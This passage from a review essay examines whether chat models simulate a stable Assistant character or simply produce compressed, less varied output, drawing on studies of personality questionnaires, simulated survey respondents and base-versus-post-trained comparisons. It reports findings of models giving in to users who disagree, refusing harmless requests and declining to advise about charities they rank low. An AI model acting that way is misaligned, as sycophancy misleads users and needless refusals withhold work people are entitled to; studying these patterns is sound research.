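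To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the reply with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both statistically far from zero. For each standard deviation increase in a reply's log-probability lead, its odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave somewhat lower estimates, 0.46 and 0.49.

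In a second check, *Verbalized Sampling* tested five smaller base models on four sets of preference data. The models gave the preferred reply the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because quality itself may make a reply more probable, and because GPT-4 rather than people rated the replies in one of the four sets. Quality could partly explain even the HelpSteer result, since one of two equally correct replies can be clearer and better organised, and clear writing may well be more probable too.

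*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) found almost no correlation between a reference model's probabilities and the scores of one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B. It also found that shorter replies had higher probabilities, so length may have hidden any preference for familiar wording. Zhang and colleagues measured that preference per token, so the two results may not conflict.

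However, measuring per token creates a problem for the paper's own theory. The estimates of α are for the average log-probability of a token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For a reply of n tokens, the average is the total divided by n, so the exponent should be 1 + α/(nβ). If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, a one-token answer such as "4" gets an exponent of 7, which is enough to turn a mild preference into a near-certainty. But a reply of 100 tokens gets an exponent of only 1.06, which narrows the choice of each word about as much as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.94. Applying an α estimated from written replies to single ratings is also a guess.

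The bias can still change a long reply substantially, because it affects which speaker the model simulates. Suppose one speaker writes conventional prose and another writes eccentric prose, and the conventional speaker's tokens average 0.5 higher in log-probability. The bias adds about 0.3 to the reward of the conventional replies. With β at 0.1, this multiplies the conventional speaker's odds by roughly e³, or 20. A preference for familiar text could therefore favour a conventional character over an eccentric one while hardly narrowing the word choice of either.

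The reference distribution often comes from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, rather than from the base model, and p in the formula is then the fine-tuned model's distribution. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's output. Some models came out more uniform than their training data and others more varied. On this evidence, preference training is the more likely source of general compression, though supervised fine-tuning on a narrow set of replies would still teach narrow replies.

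A model may still be able to produce the lost variety if prompted differently. Zhang and colleagues found that models asked for a joke about coffee tend to repeat one joke, and that asking instead for five jokes with their probabilities gives much more varied results. On a diversity scale from 0 to 100, jokes on a range of topics averaged 30 when the prompt asked for one at a time and 62.5 with this method. Asking for five jokes without probabilities gave 58.8, so the probabilities added little for jokes. They helped more with stories, which scored 22 when the prompt asked for one story, 30 when it asked for a list, and 35 when it asked for a list with probabilities.

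*Verbalized Sampling* explains this by treating a list as a single reply. The most typical list of five jokes contains five different jokes, so even a completely sharpened model can produce variety when asked for a list. But a comedian with a favourite joke would also repeat it when asked for one joke and tell four more when asked for five. The result shows that training has not erased the other jokes, which is consistent with both readings.

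### Chat templates and response styles

Chat programs wrap the user's words in a template, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested how much this template narrows the replies. They gave five instruction-tuned models the same tasks with the full template and with the bare instruction, without changing the models. In 41 of 45 comparisons, the replies were more varied without the template. For example, when Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short stories, the average distance between the embeddings of two endings was 0.20 with the template and 0.38 without it. When one model wrote 1,024 random news items, the full template produced mostly science stories, whereas the bare instruction also produced plenty of sport, health and politics.

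Yun and colleagues then tested which parts of the template reduced variety. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little. Even with the plain words "user" and "assistant", the replies varied much less than they did with the bare instruction. They conclude that models learn to associate a template's structure with a narrow range of replies.

The character reading explains the same results at least as well. The word "assistant" identifies the speaker, and without it the model can again give more probability to other speakers. Marks and colleagues report that when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats with no chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. Some of the extra variety in bare prompts may come from replies like this, which don't answer the request, because embedding distance can't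 distinguish a new idea from a change of subject.

A questionnaire can also bring out response styles, which are habits of using the scale that have little to do with the statements' content. Psychologists have long worried about respondents who agree with everything, avoid the ends of the scale or always choose the midpoint. A model that always answered "3" would score exactly 3.00 on every trait in every run, so its scores would cluster as tightly as possible without reflecting any personality. A model that always answered "4" would also average 3 on a trait with six ordinary and six reversed statements, because its answers to the reversed statements would count as 2.

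The midpoint style can't account for the profiles that studies have found so far. Choosing "3" can't produce the open-mindedness scores above 4.7 that ChatGPT-4o got. It might contribute to extraversion scores near 3, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 varied too much on extraversion for "3" to be their only answer. A habit of picking whichever answer sounds better would fit the profiles more closely, since it would produce high agreeableness, high conscientiousness and low neuroticism. But this habit is much harder to tell apart from an agreeable character, because someone who always gives the flattering answer and someone who really is that pleasant would fill in the questionnaire the same way.

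### The same blend, selected or sharpened

We can use speakers A and B to compare the two operations directly. Each statement has two possible answers, "agree" and "disagree", and the blend produces "agree" with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. If we count "agree" as 1 and "disagree" as 0, the variance of an answer is the probability of "agree" times the probability of "disagree". The table shows how the blend changes when training selects A, and when it instead sharpens the distribution with an exponent of 7.

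| Operation | Probability of "agree" | Variance of one answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original blend) | 42% | 0.244 |
| Select speaker A | 90% | 0.090 |
| Sharpen each answer separately | 9% | 0.086 |
| Sharpen whole sheets of ten answers | over 99.9% | 0.0004 |

Selecting A and sharpening each answer separately reduce the variance by almost the same amount, so a researcher who measured only how tightly the answers cluster couldn't tell the two models apart. Yet selecting A produces a model that agrees with nearly everything, while sharpening produces one that agrees with almost nothing. This is because sharpening makes the more common answer even more common, and "disagree" was slightly more common at the start.

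Compression can lead to the minority's answer, so a cluster away from the majority's answer need not come from a character. The last row of the table shows how this can happen. Suppose the model fills in ten statements in a single reply, so that training sharpens the probability of the whole sheet. There are 1,024 possible sheets. The most likely is the one that agrees with everything, at 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.070. The sheet that disagrees with everything comes second, at about 0.023. B is four times as common as A but much less predictable, so B's probability is spread over many sheets, while A's is concentrated on a few.

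Even an exponent of 2 makes A dominant, raising the share of sheets with six or more "agree" answers from 24% to 67%. With an exponent of 7, almost every sheet has "agree" for all ten statements. Compression alone has then selected a consistent minority character, without any reward for being that character.

The most likely set of answers is all "disagree" for questionnaires of five statements or fewer, and all "agree" for longer ones. A is more consistent than B but has less weight, and its consistency makes up for this only when there are at least six statements.

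The result also depends on whether we sharpen whole replies or single tokens. Lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities for one token at a time. With the same ten statements in one conversation and the temperature at 1/7, the program raises each token's probability to the 7th power, and the first answer is "disagree" about 91% of the time. That answer becomes part of the text and makes B the likelier speaker, so the model then disagrees with the second statement more than 99% of the time. Nearly nine sheets in ten end up all "disagree", which is B's pattern, whereas sharpening whole replies from the same blend with the same exponent gives A's. We therefore can't use a low temperature as a stand-in for what preference training does.

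Sharpening exaggerates the character it picks out. Speaker A agrees with all ten statements on only 35% of sheets, while the sharpened model does so on more than 99.9%. We could detect the compression from this excess consistency, but only if we knew from a source other than the model how much a real A would vary.

### Where the predictions differ

The formula with typicality bias shows how both readings could be true of one model. The r_true term can favour one speaker's replies while the exponent sharpens the distribution over the remaining replies, so a model may consistently simulate an agreeable Assistant and also give less varied answers than such a person would. But each process alone would have different effects, and an experiment can look for them in three places.

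The location of the cluster can help distinguish the two explanations. Sharpening never changes the order of the answers, so it can't explain why a chat model nearly always gives an answer that its base model ranked third. Selecting a character could, and so could rewarding a particular style. The comparison must use the same unit for both models, because in the example above "agree to everything" is the most likely whole sheet although "disagree" is the most likely single answer. A cluster on the base model's most likely answer is weak evidence of sharpening, since training may have selected the speaker who was already most likely.

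The explanations also predict different results on new tasks. General compression should narrow answers that have nothing to do with personality, such as the name of a US state or a number between 1 and 10. The models with the tightest questionnaire scores should then also name California most often. A settled character gives no particular reason to expect this, because a calm and agreeable person can name any state. A character should instead carry over the traits in the cluster, such as patience with a rude customer. Compression should also narrow the replies to the customer, but it should make them patient only if the base model's most likely reply was already patient. Response styles should carry over least, since they should disappear when there is no scale to fill in.

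The third is what happens when the target changes. If an experimenter asks for a quarrelsome respondent, a model that can simulate characters should shift the whole cluster, including traits the prompt never mentioned, and the new answers should vary about as much as a quarrelsome person's would. A compressed model's answers would also shift, but toward those of the most stereotyped quarrelsome person, and they would be equally tightly clustered for every character it played. If the Assistant's traits carry over into other personas, the cluster should move only part of the way toward the requested character.

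Asking a model to simulate a whole population makes the contrast sharper, because faithful answers then have to vary. Zhang and colleagues did something close to this. They had nine models play a person being persuaded to donate money, then compared the amounts with what people had given in the same situation. They measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The distance averaged 0.39 when the models generated replies one at a time, and 0.20 when they wrote several candidate replies with probabilities and the program picked one at random. The average error in matching individual donors barely fell, from 0.65 to 0.63, so the improvement was mainly in matching the spread of donations across the group.

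## Do the answers fit together as one character's would?

Researchers can look for some of these differences without access to a model's training or base version by asking the same thing in another way and checking whether the answers still agree. The table shows what each cause would produce if it acted alone. Response styles have their own column because they can be mistaken for a character on a single questionnaire.

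| Test | One simulated character | Compression | Response style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-worded items | Opposite answers | Opposite answers, if those were already the likeliest | The same answer to both |
| Reordered or reworded questions | Small changes | Small changes, except where two answers were nearly tied | Hardly any change |
| Another language | Much the same profile | Whichever answers are commonest in that language | The same numbers |
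| A different task | The same traits | Equally narrow answers | No carry-over |
| Behaviour | Fits the self-description | Fits only where the likeliest reply happens to | Unrelated to the self-description |
| Answering as somebody else | The whole profile moves, and varies as that person's would | The profile moves to a stereotype and stays tight | Little movement |

A character and compression predict nearly the same thing in the first two rows, so those tests mainly detect response styles.

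### Statements worded in both directions

An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Somebody who agrees with everything will agree with both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used such statements to separate traits from habits of using the scale. They gave 56 chat models a 300-statement Big Five questionnaire with a near-even mix of ordinary and reversed statements, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Their formula for a single answer is

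x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait, b is the respondent's tendency to answer high or low regardless of the statement, and ε is noise. The sign k is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a reversed one. A respondent therefore averages θ + b on ordinary statements and 2m − θ + b on reversed ones. The trait estimate is m plus half the difference between the two averages (ordinary minus reversed), and the bias estimate is half their sum minus m.

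Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the ordinary statements and 2.4 on the reversed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its trait score is 3.9 and its bias is 0.3. Another model averages 4.2 and 3.8, which gives a trait score of 3.2 and a bias of 1.0. Both models would score 4.2 on a questionnaire without reversed statements.

Across many respondents, the covariance between the two averages equals the variance of the bias b minus the variance of the trait θ. The correlation is therefore negative when respondents differ mainly in their traits and positive when they differ mainly in their bias. Depending on the trait, it ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for the models. Meyer and colleagues calculate that bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, but only 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 statements,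 but the correlations stayed positive when those models were excluded.

Questionnaires with few reversed statements make the models look more consistent than they are. Across 29 personality and risk measures, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average when a measure had almost no reversed statements, but at about zero when it was balanced.

These results make it hard to treat differences between models as differences in temperament. They are weaker evidence about the profile the models share, because if all 56 models simulated the same Assistant, their traits would hardly differ and most of the remaining variation would be bias. If that Assistant were calm and agreeable, though, the models' estimated traits should fall well to one side of the midpoint. But the estimates clustered near it, so a strong common character is hard to find, at least in this group of models.

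Most of the models were small, however. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The ten proprietary models had an average bias of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average person. Some models' answers leaned towards the high end of the scale and others' towards the low end, so Meyer and colleagues doubt that sycophancy or any other common product of post-training causes the bias.

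### Why low correlations can mislead

Psychologists often judge whether answers fit together by correlating them. People who call themselves tidy, for example, tend to call themselves punctual too. A model with a coherent character might show similar correlations, but only if its answers vary. Similarly, when a university admits students for their excellent exam results, those results predict later grades poorly because everyone's exam results are nearly the same.

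The range-restriction formula gives the size of the effect. If two answers correlate at r, and the standard deviation of one of them shrinks to a fraction u of its former size, the new correlation is

r′ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Cutting the first item's standard deviation to 30% of its original value lowers a correlation of 0.5 to 0.15/√0.7725, or about 0.17. A one-point difference on the first item still goes with the same average difference on the second, but such differences are rarer, so the relationship is harder to see against the scatter.

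The formula assumes that the scatter stays the same. If every answer moved 70% of the way towards its average, so that the scatter shrank too, the correlation would remain 0.5. If all the answers to an item are identical, the correlation can't be calculated. *Matching-LLM* (2024) compared 30 pairs of survey questions per country, but could calculate a correlation for only 19 pairs in a simulated American sample and 27 in a Chinese one, because the model's answers were nearly constant.

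Correlations across repeated runs of one model pose a further problem, because they can be higher in a model that keeps changing speakers than in one that has settled on a single character. Speakers A and B from the previous section agree with any statement 90% and 30% of the time. If a model blends them with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and answers two statements in one conversation, the answers correlate at about 0.24 across runs, because A answers in some runs and B in others. If training selects A alone, the correlation drops to zero, because A's remaining variation is chance and is independent from one answer to the next.

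### New orders, wordings and languages

Changing the order of the questions avoids this difficulty, since it only requires comparing a model's answers to the same question. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2026), gave open models ranging from 1 billion to several hundred billion parameters two personality questionnaires in 250 random orders. They set the temperature to zero to minimize variation from sampling, and kept earlier questions and answers in the context. The models answered the same question differently depending on what came before it. Larger models varied less, but even those above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations of more than 0.3 points.

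A standard deviation of 0.3 points is weak support for Tosato and colleagues' conclusion that current models may lack the basis for consistent behaviour. A model that answers "5" nine times in ten and "4" the tenth time has exactly that standard deviation, and people also change some answers when they retake a questionnaire. The larger models' steadier answers are also not clear evidence of a firmer character. Their average scores were more extreme, often beyond the usual human range, and Tosato and colleagues note that the limits of the scale may account for the reduced variation.

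When models reasoned before answering, their answers varied more in most cases, even though each token was usually more predictable. Each run probably produced a different justification and then an answer that matched it. A fixed character could also reach varied conclusions, but we would expect its reasons to favor the same answer more often than not.

Models above 50 billion parameters answered more consistently when their earlier answers stayed in view, while smaller models answered less consistently. The larger models may be using their earlier answers as clues to who is speaking, as the persona-mixture account suggests, or they may simply be copying their earlier choices. Rewriting the questionnaires to suit language models, for example by replacing being "depressed, blue" with focusing on negative aspects, left the variation in answers about the same.

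Translation is a more drastic rewording, and its results are mixed. ChatGPT-4o seemed equally open-minded in English and Mandarin, which a character that spans languages would explain. Gemini seemed more conscientious in Mandarin, which could be because the common answers differ between the two languages' training text. But a single character might also produce that difference, since bilingual people may describe themselves somewhat differently in each language.

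### Simulated publics that agree with themselves too much

When each respondent is supposed to be a different person, the usual complaint is that answers to different questions correlate too strongly. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) had 28 models answer 52 attitude questions as people with assigned demographic traits, and compared the answers with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. They measured *constraint*, which is how much a person's answer to one question limits their likely answers to the others. One measure was the share of all variation that falls along a single dimension, which would be large if knowing whether someone is left-wing or right-wing were enough to predict most of their opinions.

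The simulated respondents showed much more constraint than real ones, meaning that their opinions on different issues were more tightly connected. Their answers overemphasised the main dimension of opinion and lacked some of the smaller ones. Political scientists have long known that real opinions are loosely connected. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites Philip Converse's 1964 argument that tightly connected beliefs are concentrated among the politically engaged. The simulated respondents therefore look like a public in which nearly everyone follows politics closely.

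*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) suggests how this happens. In the study, 14,000 synthetic respondents, each built from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, answered 15 attitude questions. The answers from Gemini and GPT-5-mini correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average for people with those attributes, compared with only 0.44 for the real participants' answers, so the synthetic respondents were more typical of their groups than the actual members were. The synthetic answers also varied in about five effective dimensions, compared with nearly ten for people.

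A correlation of 0.44 means the attributes explain about a fifth of the variation in people's answers. The rest comes from individual differences and chance. If a model drops most of that remainder, its answers to all 15 questions depend on the same few attributes, so they become more strongly correlated. Barrie and Cerina's results support this explanation, since accounting for the assigned traits reduced constraint far more for the models than for people.

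Losing variety can thus lower correlations, if respondents become more alike but the scatter in their answers remains, or raise them, if the scatter disappears but respondents still differ. For simulated publics, less scatter within each persona's answers would be enough to explain the excess correlation, even if the Assistant character had not influenced them.

### More than a thousand assigned personas

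Xiao and colleagues studied the same problem in personality. They drew 2,000 combinations of their 26 attributes, removed the 856 that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant, and had eight models answer the 44-item Big Five questionnaire as each of the remaining 1,144 personas. They compared the results with the answers of 2,058 Americans. Each completed questionnaire is treated as a point, and three measures describe the shape of the cloud these points form.

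*Coverage* is the share of the human range that the personas reach. Around each person's point, the researchers draw a sphere that extends to that person's k-th nearest human neighbour, and they count the spheres that contain at least one persona. The *Hopkins statistic* measures clumping:

H = P / (P + G)

P is the total distance from randomly placed points to their nearest personas, and G is the total distance from an equal number of sampled personas to their nearest neighbours. In a clumped population, G is small because each persona has close neighbours, and P is large because random points tend to land in empty space, so H approaches 1. H is about 0.5 for an irregular but unclumped cloud and lower for an evenly spaced grid.

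The third measure, *local intrinsic dimensionality*, estimates in how many directions the forms vary around a given point. If r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₖ are the distances to the nearest neighbours, the estimate is

d = −1 / [average of log(rᵢ/rₖ)]

where the average runs over the k − 1 neighbours closer than the k-th. In a space with many dimensions, most neighbours lie near the outer edge. The ratios are then close to 1, their logarithms are close to 0, and d is large.

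The last two columns below show the effective number of answer options in use, out of five, calculated with a slightly different formula from the one used for the emotion ratings. The moral items are 131 dilemmas in which the persona judges who was in the wrong. There are no human answers for these items.

| Respondents | Coverage | Local dimensions | Hopkins | Options used, personality | Options used, moral |
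|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 14.4 | 0.57 | 3.69 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 0.69 | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.71 | 2.98 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 5.8 | 0.68 | 3.02 | 2.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 0.70 | 3.23 | 1.83 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 0.91 | 1.36 | 4.27 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 4.6 | 0.72 | 2.35 | 1.95 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 6.8 | 0.65 | 3.58 | 3.21 |
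| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 0.50 | 4.49 | 2.86 |

No model resembles the human population on all three measures. Seven of the eight are more clumped than people and vary in at most half as many directions. MiniMax-M2-Her varies in more directions, but almost entirely outside the human range. Adding up to 1,100 personas did little to reduce these differences.

Part of the clumping probably comes from the prompts. The 26 attributes include a low, neutral or high level for each Big Five trait, so a model can fill in the form by looking up those five levels and ignoring the rest of the description. Forms filled in this way would vary in roughly five directions, which is close to the result for most of the models. The models certainly used the levels. In Qwen3-32B's answers, personas with high and low levels of a trait differed by 13.7 standard deviations on average, and psychologists call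 a difference of 2 huge. The people in the comparison had no assigned levels, and the personas were not modelled on them. However, when Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of those 2,058 people, its answers still formed separate clusters.

This is poor evidence for a single Assistant behind every persona, because the personas move to opposite ends of the scale, whereas a single Assistant would pull them all towards one agreeable profile. The pattern looks more like a set of stereotypes, each with most of its individual variation removed, which is what we would expect from compression when the target changes.

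CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained further on characters from literature, fits neither reading well. On the personality questionnaire it answered only 1, 3 or 5, and 83.7% of its answers were 3. But on the moral dilemmas it used more of the scale than any other model. A model that had become good at playing many characters should vary on both tasks, and a model with generally narrowed output should vary on neither.

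The extra training reduced the options in use from 3.36 to 1.36 for personality but raised them from 2.99 to 4.27 for the dilemmas. The compression reading could explain part of this difference, because the effect of sharpening depends on the starting point. If the five moral options begin at 22%, 21%, 20%, 19% and 18%, raising the probabilities to the 7th power still leaves about 4.1 effective options, while the same exponent would turn a modest preference for "3" into near-certainty. But this doesn't explain why the dilemma answers became more varied. Sharpening could widen a population's answers if different personas favoured different options, but then the personas' attributes should predict the answers, and political ideology explained only 0.3% of the variation.

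The more likely explanation is a response style specific to the questionnaire. CoSER-Llama-8B's personality scores still followed the assigned trait levels, with a rank correlation of 0.80, so the model may answer "3" unless the assigned level clearly warrants a 1 or 5. Its variety on the dilemmas may be mostly noise. Giving each persona the dilemmas several times would test this. The researchers did collect three self-introductions from each persona, and for CoSER-Llama-8B only 28% of the variation in the introductions' language came from differences between personas.

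Qwen3-4B shows the opposite pattern. It has the best coverage on personality but almost no variety on the dilemmas, and on 17 of them it gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas. Evidently, how narrow a model's answers are on one task doesn't reliably predict how narrow they will be on another. This is evidence against a single kind of compression that affects every task equally, but not against narrowing that varies by task. The table can't show when the narrowing arose, because Xiao and colleagues tested no base models, which they say can't reliably follow a persona instruction.

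### Do models act as they describe themselves?

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues compared how 12 chat models described themselves with how they behaved in psychological tasks. One task was a card game that measures risk-taking, and another tested whether a model abandons its view of a moral dilemma when a user disagrees. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction that research on people predicts, and chance would give 50%. Telling a model to be agreeable strongly raised its agreeableness score but hardly affected how often it gave in to the user.

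The first of these results is weaker evidence against a character than it seems. Broad traits predict specific behaviour poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Han and colleagues also looked for such correlations within each model, across different temperatures, system prompts and repeated runs. A model with a steady character would vary little across these conditions, and most of that variation would be noise, which can't predict behaviour. The failed instruction is stronger evidence, because the self-description changed without a matching change in behaviour.

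Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked models more specific questions, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, instead of whether they were cautious. When 11 models answered such questions and then did the task in the same conversation, their stated intentions correlated with their behaviour at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, about as well as in people. Big Five scores correlated with behaviour at no more than 0.07.

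Much of this agreement vanished when the questions and the task came in separate conversations. The correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but the one for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07. Models stated similar intentions about sycophancy in both settings but behaved differently, which suggests that the questionnaire had influenced their behaviour when it was in the same conversation as the task. Only two of the models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall. Assigning the models detailed characters made their self-descriptions steadier across conversations but did not make their behaviour match those descriptions.

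Comparing models with one another avoids relying on small fluctuations within each. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times, and their answers formed five reliable scales. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of the replies on the five qualities the scales measured.

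The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40. For guardedness (caution and readiness to refuse), it was −0.14, even though raters' scores were most reliable for that quality. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but raters found it slightly more guarded. Lack of variation can't explain this mismatch, since the models differed reliably in both their self-descriptions and their behavior. The estimates are rough because they come from only 25 models, and the comparison can't show whether a description shared by all the models, such as being helpful, is accurate.

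On a scale of adaptable, well-structured helpfulness, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. Controlling for length and formatting didn't remove the correlation with the models' ratings. This favours the idea of a shared mental model, since the models that answered the questionnaire and the ones that judged the replies may have drawn on the same picture of a good assistant. Contreras treats this as suggestive, because the data can't rule out the simpler explanation that all three measures reflect one underlying quality.

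Models' preferences have predicted their behavior better than their traits have. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute had five leading models choose between every pair of 72 entities that a user might donate to, and ranked the entities by how often each model preferred them. In separate conversations, the models advised a user where to give money. The rankings from the choices and from the advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. All five models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low, though nobody had told them to act on their preferences.

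The effect faded as the tasks became less like the original question. When a correct answer to a reading question would supposedly win money for one of the entities, two models did better for those they preferred, by less than one percentage point. One did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. On longer tasks that required software tools, Slama and colleagues found no effect, although they tested too few entities to detect a small one.

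Steady preferences are consistent with a character, and the even performance may be too, since a conscientious assistant would work equally hard whichever charity stood to benefit. But the advice question is similar to the preference question, and the model could answer both from the same associations in its training text. Sharpening would keep those associations in the same order and make the choices more regular. Results in which a self-description predicts behaviour in a quite different setting would be the hardest to explain by compression, but so far they are rare.

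### Answering as somebody else

Having a model retake a questionnaire as someone else can show whether its scores depend on who is speaking or on the questionnaire itself. In EarthPilot's *If LLMs are all persona, whose persona are they?*, 31 models from seven companies answered a set of personality tests once as themselves and once as a typical human. The typical human scored lower on openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness, and 1.69 points higher on neuroticism on a five-point scale.

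A fixed habit of choosing certain numbers can't produce such a gap, because the scale was the same both times. The models evidently took account of who was supposed to be answering. They also seem to have exaggerated the difference, since in the survey figures given earlier for another Big Five questionnaire, the average person scored only about 1.1 points above GPT-4o on neuroticism. Exaggeration suggests a stereotype of people, but a character that thinks people are easily upset might give the same answers. We would also need to know how much the answers varied for each target to tell the readings apart.

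EarthPilot compared only the answers models gave as themselves and as a typical human. Also asking them to answer as a typical AI assistant would help separate the two forms of the character reading. If a model described itself and the typical assistant identically, its self-description might come from a stored picture of AI systems. If the two descriptions differed, and the differences matched the model's behaviour, it would be more plausible that the model was enacting a character of its own.

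It did cover successive releases, which sometimes differ more from each other than competing models do. Self-rated narcissism fell from 4.29 in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2.00 in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A tendency to agree with statements could account for some of that difference, since agreeing with six of the nine narcissism statements in the standard test raises the score. But with the standard scoring, a model that strongly agreed with all nine would get only 3.67, so the older Gemini must also have rejected some of the modest statements. A picture of AI systems learned from widely shared text would be unlikely to change so much between two releases, so Google's own training is the more probable cause.

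## What does comparison with the base model show?

Google doesn't publish a base model for Gemini, so outsiders can't check how it answered before post-training. Other developers publish both a base model and the chat model built from it, so outsiders can ask both the same questions and see when a cluster appeared. If the base model's answers already cluster, the cause is the training text or the question itself. If only the chat model's answers cluster, the cause is post-training.

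Where the answers cluster also helps show what post-training did. If a base model's most common answer to an item is 3 and the chat model nearly always answers 3, the cluster could reflect either a simulated character or narrowed output. If the chat model nearly always answers 5, making 3 more likely can't be the whole of what post-training did.

Even a base model whose answers scatter may already contain the character. A character with a weight of 2% has a better than even chance of filling in none of thirty forms, but post-training could still select it.

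### Replies before and after post-training

Kang and colleagues made the fullest comparison of spread, testing seven base models and their post-trained versions on Reddit threads, chatbot logs and task-oriented dialogues. Each model wrote eight versions of what a person in the conversation would say next.

One of their measures, Self-BLEU, scores how many of the short word sequences in each of the eight versions also occur in the others. It is near 0 when the versions share almost no phrases and 1 when they are identical. The Vendi score estimates the number of distinct meanings among the versions. It takes the eigenvalues λ of a table of embedding similarities between every pair, scales them to add up to one, and computes exp(−Σ λ ln λ). Eight identical replies would score 1, and eight unrelated ones would score 8. Two replies with a similarity of 0.6 would score about 1.65.

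These are the results for Reddit.

| Model | Self-BLEU, base | Self-BLEU, post-trained | Vendi, base | Vendi, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.012 | 0.055 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.015 | 0.079 | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.011 | 0.170 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.011 | 0.202 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.009 | 0.295 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.012 | 0.314 | 6.3 | 3.3 |

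The base models score almost the same on both measures, while the post-trained models differ a great deal. How much variety a chat model loses therefore seems to depend on its developer's post-training. The Self-BLEU figures probably understate the repetition, because Kang and colleagues removed exact duplicates before scoring.

Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step, shows the same change. The base version of Qwen2.5-14B had a perplexity of 13 on real Reddit comments and 16 on its own. After post-training, its perplexity was 32 on the real comments and 3 on its own. Sharpening would lower a model's perplexity on its own text and raise it on other people's, but so would a switch to a single confident speaker whom few Reddit users resemble.

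Post-trained models also differed from base models in what they said. In the travel-planning dialogues, the simulated traveller had a private list of preferences, such as outdoor seating. People expressed about 0.9 preferences per message and base models 0.9 to 1.2, but post-trained models expressed 2.8 to 6.6. When the other speaker opened by asking how the traveller was, one base model just returned the greeting, while its post-trained version went straight on to ask for COVID-friendly places. This could be an eager, well-organised Assistant showing through the role, or a habit of treating any list in the prompt as instructions to carry out.

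In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) had earlier looked for variety in how models associate and compare concepts. In one task, people chose which of 88 colours they most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". Each person answered twice, so the researchers could separate disagreement between people from inconsistency in each person's answers. In the other task, people judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third.

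Murthy and colleagues tested ten open models and found that those with preference training generally gave answers no more varied than their counterparts without it. The Gemma models were an exception in the colour task when the researchers varied the temperature. Some of the counterparts had already been instruction-tuned, so the result is more about preference training than post-training as a whole. They also found that putting unrelated, randomly shuffled text in the prompt increased variety more than assigning personas did, so more varied answers need not come from more speakers or more realistic ones.

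### Do post-trained models make personas more alike?

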